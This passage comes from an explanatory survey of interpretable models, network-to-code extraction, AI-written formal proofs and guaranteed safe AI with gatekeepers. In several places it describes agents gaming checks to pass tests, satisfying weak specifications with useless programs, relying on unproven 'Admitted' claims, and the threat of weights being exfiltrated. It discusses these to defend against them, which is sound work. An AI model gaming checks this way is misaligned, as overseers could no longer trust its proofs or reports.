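| Transformer Program, finding names in news reports | Standard transformer | Score of 76.1 against 70.5 |
| Weight-sparse transformer | Dense model of similar ability | 100 to 1,000 times the computation |

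The table leaves out the Discrete Transformer because its comparison with MIPS doesn't show how well an ordinary transformer would do on the same tasks.

Sparse models need more computation than dense ones, both in training and every time they run. If a dense model cost $1 million to train, an equally capable sparse one would cost $100 million to $1 billion. Much of this difference is due to hardware. Graphics processors get most of their speed from units that multiply solid blocks of numbers. On an H100 chip, these units perform about 989 trillion operations per second, compared with about 60 trillion for the rest of the chip. A sparse model can't use them efficiently because its non-zero weights are scattered. Gao and colleagues think both the software and the training method can be improved, but they conclude that sparse models can never be as efficient as dense ones and are unlikely to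 reach the level of the best models.

With the total number of weights fixed, forcing more of them to zero makes the circuits smaller but the model worse. Widening the model while keeping the same number of non-zero weights makes the circuits smaller and the model better, but the team had difficulty keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights.

Readable models could be useful without replacing ordinary ones. In the forum post *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, a member of the team writes that sparsity comes at "a terrible cost" and that having to train a special model is a downside they accept to get clean circuits. The paper proposes a series of sparse models, up to one as capable as GPT-3, which researchers could study to learn what to look for in dense models. This will only help if dense models use similar mechanisms.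 The bracket trick is some evidence that they do, but two models can make the same mistake for different reasons.

The team also tried to connect the two kinds of model with what they call bridges. A bridge translates the activations at one point in a dense model into those of a sparse model, and back. The researchers train the sparse model and the bridges together, so that a computation can start in one model and finish in the other with good predictions. In one test, they gave both models a string that opened with a double quote. They changed the sparse model's "quote type" signal to its value for a single quote and translated that change into the dense model. The dense model's probability of closing with a single quote rose steeply. A similar test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect.

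Both tests used dense and sparse models with four layers. They suggest that a readable signal in the sparse model corresponds to something that affects the dense model's output, but they aren't evidence that the dense model computes it with the same circuit. A bridge is a kind of sparse autoencoder, so the translation can lose information. Bridges might be more practical for a narrow range of inputs, and Gao and colleagues suggest training them only on cases that matter for safety, such as deception.

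Another way to reduce the computation needed is to start from a dense model that is already trained. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) approximates each weight matrix by the product of two matrices that are mostly zeros. This creates intermediate units with few connections, and in tests on single matrices it needed less than 1% of the data that competing methods use. The team replaced one matrix in a model with 27 billion weights and, with some further training, all 48 attention and neuron matrices in the smallest GPT-2. But the product only approximates the original matrix, and fewer connections don't guarantee that a person will understand the units.

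The other reply to the objection is that a readable model may be good enough for a narrow job. The best example so far is finding names in news reports. Friedman and colleagues trained a Transformer Program and a standard transformer on about 14,000 sentences to mark people, places and organisations. The readable model scored higher, so the restriction did not hurt performance at this small scale. One rule in its code makes it more likely to label a word as a place if the word before it is "at" or "In". A developer could see from this rule that the program might mislabel "Microsoft" as a place in the phrase "at Microsoft". But the program combines this rule with many others to score each label, so the developer would still have to run it to find out which label scores highest.

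## Replacing the network with written and verified code

Developers can also deploy ordinary code instead of a network. A network may still help produce that code: a simpler program can imitate the network's behaviour, or a language model can write the program along with a proof that a machine checks. The network remains hard to read, but this matters less because it doesn't run when somebody uses the program.

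### Programs that imitate a network

In 2018, Abhinav Verma and colleagues used a trained network to find a readable controller for a simulated racing car, which they described in *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*. The controller, or policy, takes sensor readings such as the car's position on the track and returns actions such as how hard to accelerate. Lap times alone are a poor guide in the search for such a program, because many candidates crash at an early bend, and a crash doesn't show which line was at fault. The team therefore trained a network first and measured how far each candidate program was from it:

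distance = sum of |program's action − network's action| over many recorded situations

The search makes small changes to the program and keeps those that bring its behavior closer to the network's. It also lets the program drive to collect new situations. If the network always stays in the middle of the track, its races don't show how to get back from the edge, and a program that imitates only those races may crash after its first small error.

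Verma and colleagues chose the general form of the program in advance. The program computes each action with a standard control formula, which multiplies the current error, the sum of past errors and the latest change in the error each by a number that the search finds, then adds the results. For the accelerator, the error is the gap between the engine's speed and a target, which is slightly lower when the car is away from the middle of the track. An engineer who wants a more cautious car can lower the target.

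The program was readable but somewhat slower than the network. It took about 62 seconds to lap one track, compared with about 54 for the network. On a harder track, it took about 2 minutes 39 seconds, compared with about 1 minute 50 seconds. But the program could drive more smoothly and coped better with tracks that were new to it.

Osbert Bastani, Yewen Pu and Armando Solar-Lezama emphasize proofs more in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, from the same year. Their method, VIPER, produces a decision tree, which chooses an action through a series of yes-or-no tests on the inputs. VIPER runs the tree, records what the network would have done in each situation that comes up, adds these examples to its data and fits a new tree.

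A small tree can't copy a network everywhere, so VIPER gives more weight to situations in which a mistake is expensive. It uses the network's estimate Q(s, a) of the total future reward for taking action a in situation s:

weight of s = highest Q(s, a) − lowest Q(s, a)

In the video game Pong, for example, moving the paddle up might be worth 10 points and moving it down 9.9 while the ball is far away, so the weight is only 0.1. When the ball is about to pass the paddle, the same two moves might be worth 10 and 0, which gives a weight of 10. A tree that makes mistakes only while the ball is far away loses almost no points.

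A tree with 769 nodes achieved a perfect score in Pong. For a simplified version of the game, 31 nodes were enough, and the team proved that this smaller tree never loses. It has 15 questions and 16 possible outcomes, so a verifier has at most 16 cases to consider for each decision, compared with up to 2³⁰⁰ for an ACAS Xu network with 300 ReLU neurons. The team also had equations for the ball's motion, so it could prove that whenever the ball comes down from the upper half of the field, the paddle sends it back there. Repeating this argument covers the whole game, whereas the ACAS Xu proofs covered only one piece of advice at a time.

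A person can read the smaller tree's 15 questions, but few would want to read the larger tree's 384. Both trees also received the positions and speeds of the ball and paddle, not the pixels on the screen, so somebody had already chosen variables with meaningful names. In 2024, Hector Kohler and colleagues made such trees easier to change with INTERPRETER, which turns a network into a compact tree program. They edited some of these programs to correct agents that had learned the wrong goal in Atari games.

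A language model can do the search instead. Developers can show it records of what the network did, run the code it writes, and show it the cases where the code and the network give different outputs. Unlike a tree-fitting algorithm, it can also add names and comments. The code may still differ from the network on untested inputs, even if the two match in every test. But if developers deploy the code, they can prove properties of it directly.

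### Why nobody has to trust the author

If a language model can write the controller from a description, it doesn't need a network to imitate. But the model makes mistakes, and agents sometimes cheat to pass tests, so somebody has to check the code. One way to check it is to have the model also write a formal proof that the code meets a specification.

The kernel of a proof assistant, the small part that checks proofs, accepts only valid ones, whoever wrote them. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, therefore argues that it doesn't matter if a language model hallucinates while writing a proof, because the kernel will reject the result and the model has to try again. If 99 out of 100 attempts are nonsense, the developer pays for about 100 attempts, but the one that passes is valid. Retrying until the code passes a set of tests is risky, because the model may eventually find a way to cheat.

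This also meets Filan's condition that a method should rest on a trusted algorithm instead of another machine-learning system, because the guarantee comes from the checker even though the language model does the difficult work.

However, the checker only compares a proof with a statement, so an agent can still cheat by changing the statement or leaving gaps. Rocq has a command, `Admitted`, which accepts a claim without proof so that people can return to it later. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) describes Aria, a system that rejects proofs if they use this command or if a required intermediate result has disappeared. Even with these checks, Aria completed every proof in one collection, where earlier language-model provers had completed barely one in eight.

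The largest proof so far is in mathematics, where Claude wrote 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, according to Anthropic. The proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms, and a separate program confirmed that its statement matches the one in Lean's main mathematical library. To know what Claude proved, a reader needs only the statement that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any whole number n above 2. Software specifications are rarely this short or familiar.

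### What the proofs about 123 libraries cover

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (22 October 2026) reported a collaboration with the verification company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of the compiled code (the machine instructions a processor runs) of 123 open-source libraries. People wrote these libraries in the ordinary way, so the project shows what AI can do with proofs, but not whether it can replace networks with code. The same kind of proof could, however, cover code that a language model writes.

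The project needed a specification for every library, and it took these from existing tests. Many open-source projects have fuzz harnesses, small programs that feed random bytes to a library to see whether it crashes. Lim, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-QED*, explain how the project turned a harness into a theorem:

1. A compiler combines the harness and the library into one program for RISC-V, an open processor design. It adds checks that turn invalid memory accesses and other undefined behaviour into crashes, so that such errors can't go unnoticed.
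2. Software combines this program with a formal description of RISC-V processors and Linux processes, and generates the theorem that the program never crashes. Nobody writes any part of the theorem by hand.
3. Claude writes a proof, and the Rocq kernel checks it. If Claude finds a real bug, it repairs the library, and the software generates a new theorem for the repaired version.

The theorem covers every input smaller than 64 megabytes and every operating-system response that the formal description allows. In all these cases, the program finishes normally, with no memory errors or failed assertions. Testing could not establish this, because the number of possible inputs has more than 150 million digits. The project covered 239 harnesses and found hundreds of bugs, some of which only appear with inputs of tens of megabytes. For comparison, verifying seL4, a small operating-system kernel,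 took about twenty person-years.

An agent could make a program impossible to crash by removing most of what it does. The project therefore penalised repairs, gave Claude extra credit for proving which inputs a repair affects, and kept a log of all repairs for auditing. These precautions matter because the theorem applies only to the repaired library, so people who still use the original version have no guarantee.

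*Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) puts the total length of the proofs at 180 million lines, while *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) mentions a billion. The lower figure is almost certainly right. According to Lim and colleagues, a typical proof has about 600,000 lines, and 239 proofs of that length would total 143 million. A total of 180 million is plausible if some proofs are much longer than the typical one, but a billion would require an average of more than 4 million lines per proof.

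OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) also gives 180 million, and adds that 600,000 lines of proof correspond to a program of about 18,000 machine instructions, or roughly 33 lines per instruction.

### Signal and xv6

A messaging app that never crashes can still be insecure, for example if it sends every message unencrypted. Google DeepMind chose to verify a property much closer to what users care about. In *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini*, Kohli and Chaudhuri (2026) report that agents called AlphaProof Code verified the core cryptographic protections of the messaging app Signal, down to the machine instructions.

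EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) notes that the proof covers a test program for sessions and messages between two people, not the whole app or all of libsignal, the library the program comes from. The article gives the proof's length as about 6.5 million lines of Lean, while DeepMind's announcement says "over three million". The larger number may include work that the agents produced but did not use in the final proof. Without evidence for that, DeepMind's figure is safer to quote.

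An operating-system kernel is harder to verify than a library that processes one input at a time, because several processors may run the kernel at once and share memory. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) describes a proof about both xv6, a small teaching kernel, and a program that runs on it. Agents helped write 1.6 million lines of Rocq for 8,725 machine instructions, or about 183 lines per instruction.

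| Program | What the agents proved | Length of the proof |
|---|---|---|
| 239 test programs for 123 libraries | No crash on any input under 64 megabytes | About 180 million lines of Rocq |
| Test program for Signal messages between two people | Core cryptographic protections | Over 3 million lines of Lean |
| xv6 kernel and a program running on it | Correct behaviour of the program, down to the hardware model | About 1.6 million lines of Rocq |

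The xv6 proof still took a lot of human work. People laid out the overall plan, were closely involved in designing the specifications, and gave the agents instructions about three times as long as the paper.

### A sorting program that returns nothing

All these results depend on the statement that the agents had to prove. A short example shows how a specification can go wrong even when it sounds reasonable. Suppose that a developer asks for a sorting program and specifies that its output must be in order. This is valid Lean:

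```lean
def sort (xs : List Nat) : List Nat := []

theorem sort_in_order (xs : List Nat) :
    (sort xs).Pairwise (· ≤ ·) := List.Pairwise.nil
```

The program ignores its input and always returns the empty list. The theorem states that every number in the output is at most as large as the ones after it. An empty list has no numbers that could be out of order, so the proof is a single step, and the checker is right to accept it. The developer can add further requirements, but a useless program may still meet them:

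| The output must be in order and also ... | Program that meets the specification without sorting |
|---|---|
| have the same length as the input | Return a list of zeros of that length |
| have the same length and contain only numbers from the input | Repeat the input's first number |
| contain every number exactly as often as the input does | None |

With the last requirement, each list of numbers has only one correct output. But the specification still doesn't limit how long the program may take. A program that tries every possible order until it finds the right one would meet the specification, and for 20 numbers this could take 77 years at a billion orders per second. If the program sorts customers by surname, the specification allows any order among customers with the same surname.

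Many of the fuzz harnesses check for more than crashes. One check is that a file is unchanged after a library compresses and decompresses it. This is a useful test of a library that already compresses files, but it would be far too weak as a specification for new code, because a program that does nothing to the file in either step also passes. An incomplete specification is therefore more dangerous when an agent writes the program than when it proves something about an existing one.

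Wrong specifications are common even in benchmarks that specialists prepare for testing AI systems. An audit of one benchmark for verified programming found arguably wrong specifications in 80 of its 161 entries. A model that solved every entry could have given a valid proof of the wrong statement in up to 80 of them.

### A correct proof that misses a bug

Lim and colleagues constructed an example of how this could affect the proofs about libraries. Their small library opens a stream of data, reads from it in chunks and closes it. If the user asks for more data than the stream contains, the library is supposed to reduce the request. In simplified form, the code is

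```c
if (length > capacity) length = capacity;  // should be capacity - position
```

This line compares the size of the request with the size of the whole stream, when it should compare it with the number of bytes left. If the stream has 64 bytes and the user reads 40, the position moves to 40. A second request for 40 bytes is still below 64, so the library copies 40 more bytes, although only 24 are left. The last 16 bytes come from whatever is next in memory, which could be private data.

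The fuzz harness for this library opens the stream, reads once and closes it. At the first read the position is 0, so the faulty line gives the right answer, and the theorem about the harness is true for every input. But the proof doesn't cover programs that read more than once, as most real programs would.

The library's functions must be called in an order its rules allow, so calling them at random won't work. Reading from a stream before opening it may cause a crash that isn't the library's fault. Lim and colleagues propose "verification harnesses", which treat their input as a list of instructions and carry out any sequence of calls that the rules allow. A proof about such a harness covers every program that uses the library correctly. In the example, trying to prove the theorem would expose the faulty line.

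The team has published verification harnesses for 29 libraries as challenges for others to prove. They are harder to prove than fuzz harnesses because the sequence of calls can be of any length and the library's state carries over from one call to the next. Writing them also requires knowing the rules for calling each library. Agents worked out these rules from the code and documentation, and people then checked the harnesses. Without that check, an agent could mistake a bug for a rule, and the harness would exclude the calls that reveal the bug.

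Proofs can also cover only some parts of a system. In October 2025, Succinct Labs announced a plan to verify all the core components of SP1 Hypercube, which produces evidence that a computer ran a program correctly. The following May, Gunton (2026) discussed a bug in the system in *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube* and explained that the verification had established strong security properties for certain parts of it.

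Keles wants people to stop using the phrase "formally verified software" and instead say which properties of which program they have verified. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), who work for a verification company, likewise argue in *The proof is in the spec* that the bottleneck has moved from writing proofs to choosing specifications and assumptions. They give the example of Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code at Anthropic, who had a model formalise part of the company's software and got 16 sets of bug fixes from a few short prompts. The bugs were real, but finding them does not show that the rest of the code is correct.

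### Testing the specification

A proof can't establish that the specification is the right one, but people can test the specification as they test programs. In the same project as the library proofs, Anthropic also had an interpreter for part of Python generated in Rust, with a proof that it follows Python's rules. This is closer to what replacing a network would require, since both the program and its proof were new. According to OpenNET, the developers then ran more than 1.7 million random programs through the new interpreter and through CPython, the standard one, and the results matched in 99.95% of cases.

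The other 0.05% is about 850 programs. The proof had not ruled out these differences, which OpenNET describes as known edge cases. A written description of a language as large as Python is bound to simplify some details, and comparing the two interpreters shows where the simplifications matter. Such a comparison requires a reference program, which developers lack for a completely new task.

Agents can also find mistakes in specifications. *Formal Verification of an Out-of-Order Multiprocessor against an In-Order Weak-Memory ISA* (2026) is about a processor design that reorders instructions to save time but should never produce a result that a simpler reference design forbids. While working on the proof, agents noticed that the specification of the faster design allowed such results, gave examples and proposed a correct repair. Agents wrote most of the proof scripts, and people reviewed roughly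 500 lines of definitions. This division of work is sensible because the checker rejects mistakes in a proof, but people need to catch mistakes in the definitions, which can make a valid proof meaningless.

People have to trust the description of the machine and the proof checker as well as the specification. The library proofs assume a single-threaded program running on RISC-V. Most laptops and phones use other kinds of processor, and the theorem doesn't cover the instructions compiled for them. OpenNET also lists problems with multithreading, dynamic linking (loading parts of a program while it runs) and faulty hardware as remaining risks.

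### What documentation would have to add

At ten lines per minute, a person would need 1,000 hours, or about half a year of full-time work, to read a proof of 600,000 lines. Reading all 180 million lines would take 150 years. The paper on the xv6 proof describes not having to inspect the proof as an advantage, and reading it would indeed be a pointless way to find out whether the theorem is true.

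But engineers also read code to find out how a program works and where to change it. Gavran (2026), in *The Case Against Formal Verification, 50 Years Later*, observes that AI agents "leave a hole in our understanding" of the programs they write, so we need other ways to ensure that the programs are correct. Proofs can do that without giving engineers the missing understanding. An engineer who knows that a program never crashes still doesn't know why it keeps two copies of a list, or what would go wrong if someone deleted one.

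Documentation for verified code would first have to state the theorem in ordinary language, along with its assumptions and any repairs the agent made to complete the proof. For a library, it would also need the rules for calling it, since the guarantee doesn't cover programs that break them. This part can be short. For example, the sorting specification takes one sentence, and an engineer can see from it that speed isn't guaranteed.

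Explaining how the program works is harder, but the proof already contains part of the explanation. The proof of the binary adder that MIPS extracted from a network depended on the fact that `b` is the carry from the previous position at the start of each pass through the loop. Programmers call such a fact an invariant, and this one would also be a useful comment on the loop. An ordinary comment can become wrong when someone changes the code, but if a change breaks an invariant in a machine-checked proof, the checker will reject the proof.

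A proof of 600,000 lines may contain thousands of such facts, most of them about single instructions or memory addresses. Somebody has to select the few that explain the program and express them in terms of its purpose. Anthropic did something similar for Fermat's Last Theorem by publishing a written walk-through, and says a formal proof should not replace an explanation that people can understand. The xv6 team's instructions to its agents might also be a good start, because they describe the plan and the layers of the design in words.

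Proof checkers cannot verify that such an explanation is accurate. They would still accept the adder's proof if every `b` were renamed `total`, although that name would mislead a reader. A language model could write a fluent explanation of the wrong algorithm, and the proof would still be valid. Developers could base a test on the definition of readability in the first section. They could give the code and its documentation to engineers who had never worked on it, ask them to predict its output on new inputs or make a particular change, and run the program to see whether they were right.

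## How far these methods could reach for a general-purpose model

A verified adder or collision-avoidance network has one narrow job, while a general-purpose language model answers medical questions, writes software and translates poems. The model may contain too much knowledge for any short description to capture, which would make it hard to read. It is also hard to verify, because nobody has specified good behaviour across everything it does.

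### Printing a model on paper

*What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (Lillicrap and Kording, 2019) argues that a network that knows a great deal can't be compressed into something a person could grasp. Fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, but after training, its knowledge of those objects is stored in millions of weights. The code is therefore much easier to understand than the trained network.

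To estimate roughly how much compression a reader would need, suppose that a printed page holds 500 weights and that a person reads a page every two minutes, 40 hours a week, 50 weeks a year.

| Model | Weights | Printed pages | Pages after thousandfold compression | Time to read the compressed version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest GPT-2 | 124 million | 248,000 | 248 | 8 hours |
| Largest Gemma 3 | 27 billion | 54 million | 54,000 | 45 weeks |
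| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 5.6 billion | 5.6 million | 93 years |

A thousandfold compression would turn GPT-2 into a short book, but Kimi K3 would still fill 11,200 500-page volumes. To fit into one volume, the model would have to shrink from its original size by a factor of about 11 million.

In AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott compare an advanced model's terabytes of weights with an explanation of less than a kilobyte, or about a paragraph. If a billionfold compression from a terabyte to a kilobyte were possible, they argue, developers could probably make the model itself much smaller too.

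This last step is doubtful, because gradient descent doesn't search for the shortest program. The full translation of one of Huang and colleagues' small transformers had 16 million lines, but three lines were enough. The AI Frontiers essay itself mentions that models often behave much the same after researchers remove entire layers. So the size of the weights file is only an upper limit on how long a description has to be.

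There is also a limit to how short a description can be. Suppose a model stores the birth years of a million people, and each year is equally likely to be any of 100. One birth year takes log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits, so the list takes about 830 kilobytes. No method can describe every such list in less space, because n bits can distinguish at most 2ⁿ lists and there are 100^1,000,000 of them. A kilobyte has room for about 1,200 of the birth years. Real knowledge has more pattern than this, but a language model stores many facts that nobody could work out from others.

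### Keeping the knowledge as data

A list of birth years is long, but it isn't hard to read. With 50 names to a page it would fill 20,000 pages, and anyone could still look up a name and correct the year. The code that uses the list is one line:

```python
age_at_year_end = year - birth_year[person]
```

This suggests answering Lillicrap and Kording by keeping the facts in a database and turning only the procedures into code. People could then change one fact without reading the rest, just as engineers could change an entry in the 2-gigabyte lookup table behind ACAS Xu without reading the whole table. A proof about the line of code would also cover everybody in the database. It wouldn't show that the birth years are right, but people can check those one at a time.

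The split only works if a model's abilities consist of facts and fairly short procedures. Recognising a pedestrian seems to be neither. The AI Frontiers essay quotes a 2018 interview in which Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said if simple rules could do this, the problem would have been solved ages ago. Hendrycks and Hiscott think much of a model's complexity deals with cases where no simple rule gives the right answer. A compressed version would lose the unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones. For example, a short description of pedestrians might leave out someone carrying a mattress.

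Experiments could show whether a model's store of facts can be separated from its reasoning. Developers could train a small network to look facts up in a database and compare it with a large network that has to memorise them. If the small one did equally well, even on problems that require reasoning, most of the large network's weights were probably storing facts. They could then change one entry in the database and check that only the answers that depend on it change. The hardest test would be to extract code from the small network and compare the code's outputs with the network's on unusual inputs.

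Even if the small network passed the first two tests, there could still be a lot to read. A network with a billion weights would fill 2 million pages. Compressing it a thousandfold would leave 2,000 pages, which a team of engineers could read.

Evidence from existing models doesn't support a clean split between facts and procedures. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually takes changes to many neurons, so a fact is not stored like an entry in a table. Procedures are hard to isolate too. The AI Frontiers essay describes a 2023 DeepMind study in which researchers worked intensively for months to find a group of neurons involved in one task in Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion weights. When the format of the task changed slightly, those neurons accounted for less of the model's performance. But nobody had trained these models to keep facts and procedures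 apart, so the results don't rule out a model that keeps them apart.

Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend studying patterns of activity across many neurons, much as meteorologists forecast the weather without following every molecule. This may well be more useful in practice than tracing circuits, but it doesn't guarantee how a model will behave, because predictions that are usually right can still miss a rare, serious failure.

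### Provably safe systems

A proof checker can process a proof millions of pages long, which no person would read. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro build on this in *Provably Safe Systems: The Only Path to Controllable AGI* (2023), where AGI means AI that can match people at nearly any intellectual task. In their plan, developers train a network in the usual way to do a task. AI then extracts what the network has learned as code and proves that the code meets requirements that people have chosen. The hardware checks the proof and runs the code only if the proof is valid.

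Their main argument is that no system, however intelligent, can do something that is provably impossible. They apply this to a terrorist group that wants to make a virus. The AI that designs molecules, the machine that synthesises DNA and the drones that would spread the virus would each need a proof of safety before they could operate, so the attack could fail at any stage.

People would only have to read the requirements, not the extracted code, so the plan avoids the limit on how much a person can take in.

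Tegmark and Omohundro expected AI to become good at finding proofs, and it has. In *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026), Donaldson, a computer scientist at Imperial College London, describes moving from proofs to random testing around 2014 because proofs didn't scale. The seL4 kernel has 8,700 lines of C, but its main proofs ran to about 165,000 lines, and reverifying it after one feature was added took around a person-year. Donaldson considers the models of late 2025 a step change, and used one to complete a sizeable proof in Lean with no previous experience of the language. The 180 million lines of proof about open-source libraries came less than a year later.

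Extraction has advanced much less, and so far it has been automated only for small networks that do tasks such as sorting. Tegmark and Omohundro themselves worry that a system may need at least the intelligence of an AGI to turn all its own knowledge into code. In that case, the method would become available only after the systems it is meant to control had been built.

Developers could skip extraction and have a model write new code, but somebody would still have to define requirements such as "never lies" or "never invents a bioweapon". Models can't yet do this reliably. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a review of 38 studies, found that when software translates plain language into formal specifications, the results usually have correct syntax but often the wrong meaning. For example, a translation of "never email a customer without approval" might require only that somebody gave an approval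 at some earlier time. An agent could then get one approval in January, send emails for the rest of the year, and have a valid proof that it followed the translated rule.

Longer specifications also need longer proofs. Donaldson cites a study of seL4 and other large projects which suggests that the length of a proof grows with the square of the length of the statement it proves. If that also held for an AI system's requirements, a specification 100 times as long would need a proof 10,000 times as long.

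### A world model, a specification and a verifier

A proof about code can't establish the requirement "never overflow the tank" without a description of how the code affects the water. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple and colleagues, including Tegmark and Omohundro, add this description to the plan. Their approach has three parts. The world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. The specification defines which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces a proof, which others can check, that the AI meets the specification if the world model is right.

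Suppose that a neural network controls the pump of a tank that holds 100 litres. Every minute the network chooses how many litres, u, to add, and people in the building use d litres. The world model is that a level of L becomes L + u − d, and that d is always at least 2. The specification is that the level never exceeds 100. A small program called a gatekeeper sits between the network and the pump. It passes on the network's choice only if

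L + u − 2 ≤ 100

and otherwise adds no water. Because d is at least 2, the new level L + u − d can't be higher than L + u − 2, so it stays at or below 100. If the gatekeeper adds nothing, the level falls. A tank that starts at or below 100 litres therefore never overflows.

This proof depends only on the gatekeeper and the world model, so it holds for any network, including one with a trillion unreadable weights. The network's quality affects only how well it keeps the tank filled. This independence from the network is the main attraction of guaranteed safe AI for systems that nobody can read. The proof requires neither extraction nor bounds on the network's output.

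The world model gives no probabilities for the water use d, so the proof has to hold for every value from 2 upwards. Dalrymple and colleagues also want world models to include probabilities where these are known. The proof can then set a limit on the chance of harm, such as "less than one in a million per year", instead of guaranteeing that harm never happens.

### When the model of the world is wrong

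Now suppose somebody closes the main valve, so nobody can use any water. With 98 litres in the tank, the gatekeeper lets the network add 4 more, because 98 + 4 − 2 is 100. The total is actually 102 litres, so the tank overflows. The proof is valid, but its assumption that d is at least 2 is false when the valve is closed.

Adding a probability doesn't help much here. If the valve has a one-in-a-million chance of being closed in any given minute, independently of other minutes, there is a 41% chance that it will be closed at least once in a year. Without information about how full the tank will be at that moment, the verifier can prove only that the risk of an overflow is at most 41% a year.

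The critics' main objection to guaranteed safe AI is that every proof about the physical world relies on a model that may leave something out. Engineers can prove that a spacecraft's landing software follows its design, but not that the spacecraft will land safely, because the model might not include dust or a faulty transistor.

In the tank example, the gatekeeper can solve this by checking that L + u ≤ 100, which assumes only that people don't pour water back in. The proof then covers a closed valve, though the tank will sometimes be up to 2 litres less full. A world model doesn't have to predict what will happen, as long as it includes everything that could. Engineers design bridges with safety margins for similar reasons. Supporters also point out that developers can choose designs that are easy to verify, instead of proving things about whatever system they have.

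This answer works much less well for biology. A world model that allowed for every possible effect of an unfamiliar DNA sequence would have to treat nearly all new sequences as dangerous, and a synthesiser that used it to screen sequences would be of little use to researchers. To do better, the model would have to predict which sequences are harmful. *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, compares this to asking for a thousand years of progress in microbiology, and adds that about 40% of human RNA is unknown.

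To predict what a virus does to a person, a verifier would need to know the relevant physical laws and the state of that person's body, and have enough computing power to work out the consequences. Some supporters reply that physicists already know the laws that govern everyday matter, but those laws meet only the first of these requirements. A map of one cubic millimetre of human brain, published in 2024, takes up 1.4 petabytes. The sample is roughly a millionth of a brain, so a map of the whole at the same rate would take up about 1.4 million petabytes, and it would still show only the brain's structure at one moment.

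A chatbot's effects are even harder to model, because they depend on what people do with its answers. A true sentence about a vaccine's side effects can inform one reader and mislead another who sees it out of context. A world model would need to include the readers to cover both cases.

We can prove something narrower about the DNA synthesiser, for example that it never makes a sequence from a fixed list of known pathogens. Ordinary verified code could guarantee this today if the hardware works correctly, because the property is only about strings of letters. The guarantee would not stop somebody from making a new virus, and a pathogen with a few changed letters might also get through. It would still be worth having, as long as nobody describes it as a proof that the machine is harmless.

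### What became of the British programme

The British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has been funding work on these ideas since mid-2024 through a programme called Safeguarded AI, which Dalrymple first led. The programme originally aimed to show that advanced AI could be useful in safety-critical work under mathematical guarantees. The organisers hoped this would build a consensus that developers should deploy powerful AI only behind gatekeepers.

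The programme has since changed direction. ARIA (2025) explained in November 2025 that it had stopped choosing teams to develop the machine-learning part because the selection would more likely than not have ended without a successful team, and because the programme's leaders expected many of the necessary capabilities to arrive soon anyway. In the updated plan from May 2026, the new director, Nora Ammann, moves the £18 million set aside for that work to tools for modelling and proof (Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*). She also writes that a timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, so the programme will concentrate on making society more resilient, with cybersecurity first. The programme ends in late 2027.

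The programme no longer counts on gatekeepers becoming a condition for releasing powerful AI, which was the part of the plan that applied most directly to general-purpose models. The change doesn't show that guaranteed safe AI is impossible. The programme made it partly because AI had improved faster than expected, which makes the proofs easier to find.

The tools could still extend proofs to more kinds of system. For a neural network that controls a power grid, it may be too hard to prove directly that the grid stays stable. Ammann suggests looking for a certificate, a mathematical object that is hard to find but much easier to check. Suppose a controller halves the grid's deviation from its target, x, every second. The quantity x² then falls to a quarter of its value each second, which proves that the grid settles at its target from any starting point, without anyone calculating its path.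 For a complicated controller, AI could train a second network to compute a suitable quantity, and a verifier would check that this quantity always falls. This check is a verification problem like those for ACAS Xu, so it gets harder as the number of inputs grows.

One part of the programme develops ways for people to examine specifications and assumptions, such as showing them unusual cases that a specification allows. Another part addresses who should choose the acceptable level of risk.

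Ammann lists another problem that even a perfect specification wouldn't solve. Someone who receives a proof needs a good reason to believe that it is about the system they are using. A customer using a language model over the internet can check the proof but can't see which model is answering.

### Proving things about the software around a model

An operating system or a network connection is much easier to specify than a good answer to a medical question. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, argues that verification can't remove every risk, but that securing the parts people can define formally would leave AI agents with far fewer weaknesses to exploit.

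For example, suppose that verified software on a server lets out at most 10 kilobytes of data per second. If Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion weights take up one byte each, copying them through this connection would take almost nine years. (Kimi K3's weights are already public, so this only matters for a secret model of the same size.) Proving that the software enforces this limit requires no knowledge of the model. But the limit wouldn't block harmful answers, since a page of dangerous instructions is about 3 kilobytes long and would get out in a third of a second. It also wouldn't stop someone from stealing a hard drive that holds the weights.

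RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* proposes a design that combines several such protections: strictly isolated parts, hardware that lets data travel in only one direction, and verified protocols connecting the parts. According to RAND, organisations could build it with existing technology. The software would be fixed and outside connections limited, so the report recommends the design for national security and emergency response, not for general use.

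Keystone, a project at Imperial College London and EPFL in Switzerland, targets systems closer to everyday use. With funding from ARIA, Donaldson and colleagues plan to use AI and proof assistants to build verified software for serving language models to users. If they succeed, users would know that the software runs the model as specified, but not whether the model's answers are right.

Verified infrastructure matters more if developers can't be sure what a model will do, because they then depend on the software that contains it. *Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety* quotes a researcher in AI control, the study of how to use models safely even if they are working against their developers. The researcher's "survival plan" relied heavily on SSH, the standard program for logging in to remote computers, so it was important that SSH wasn't broken.

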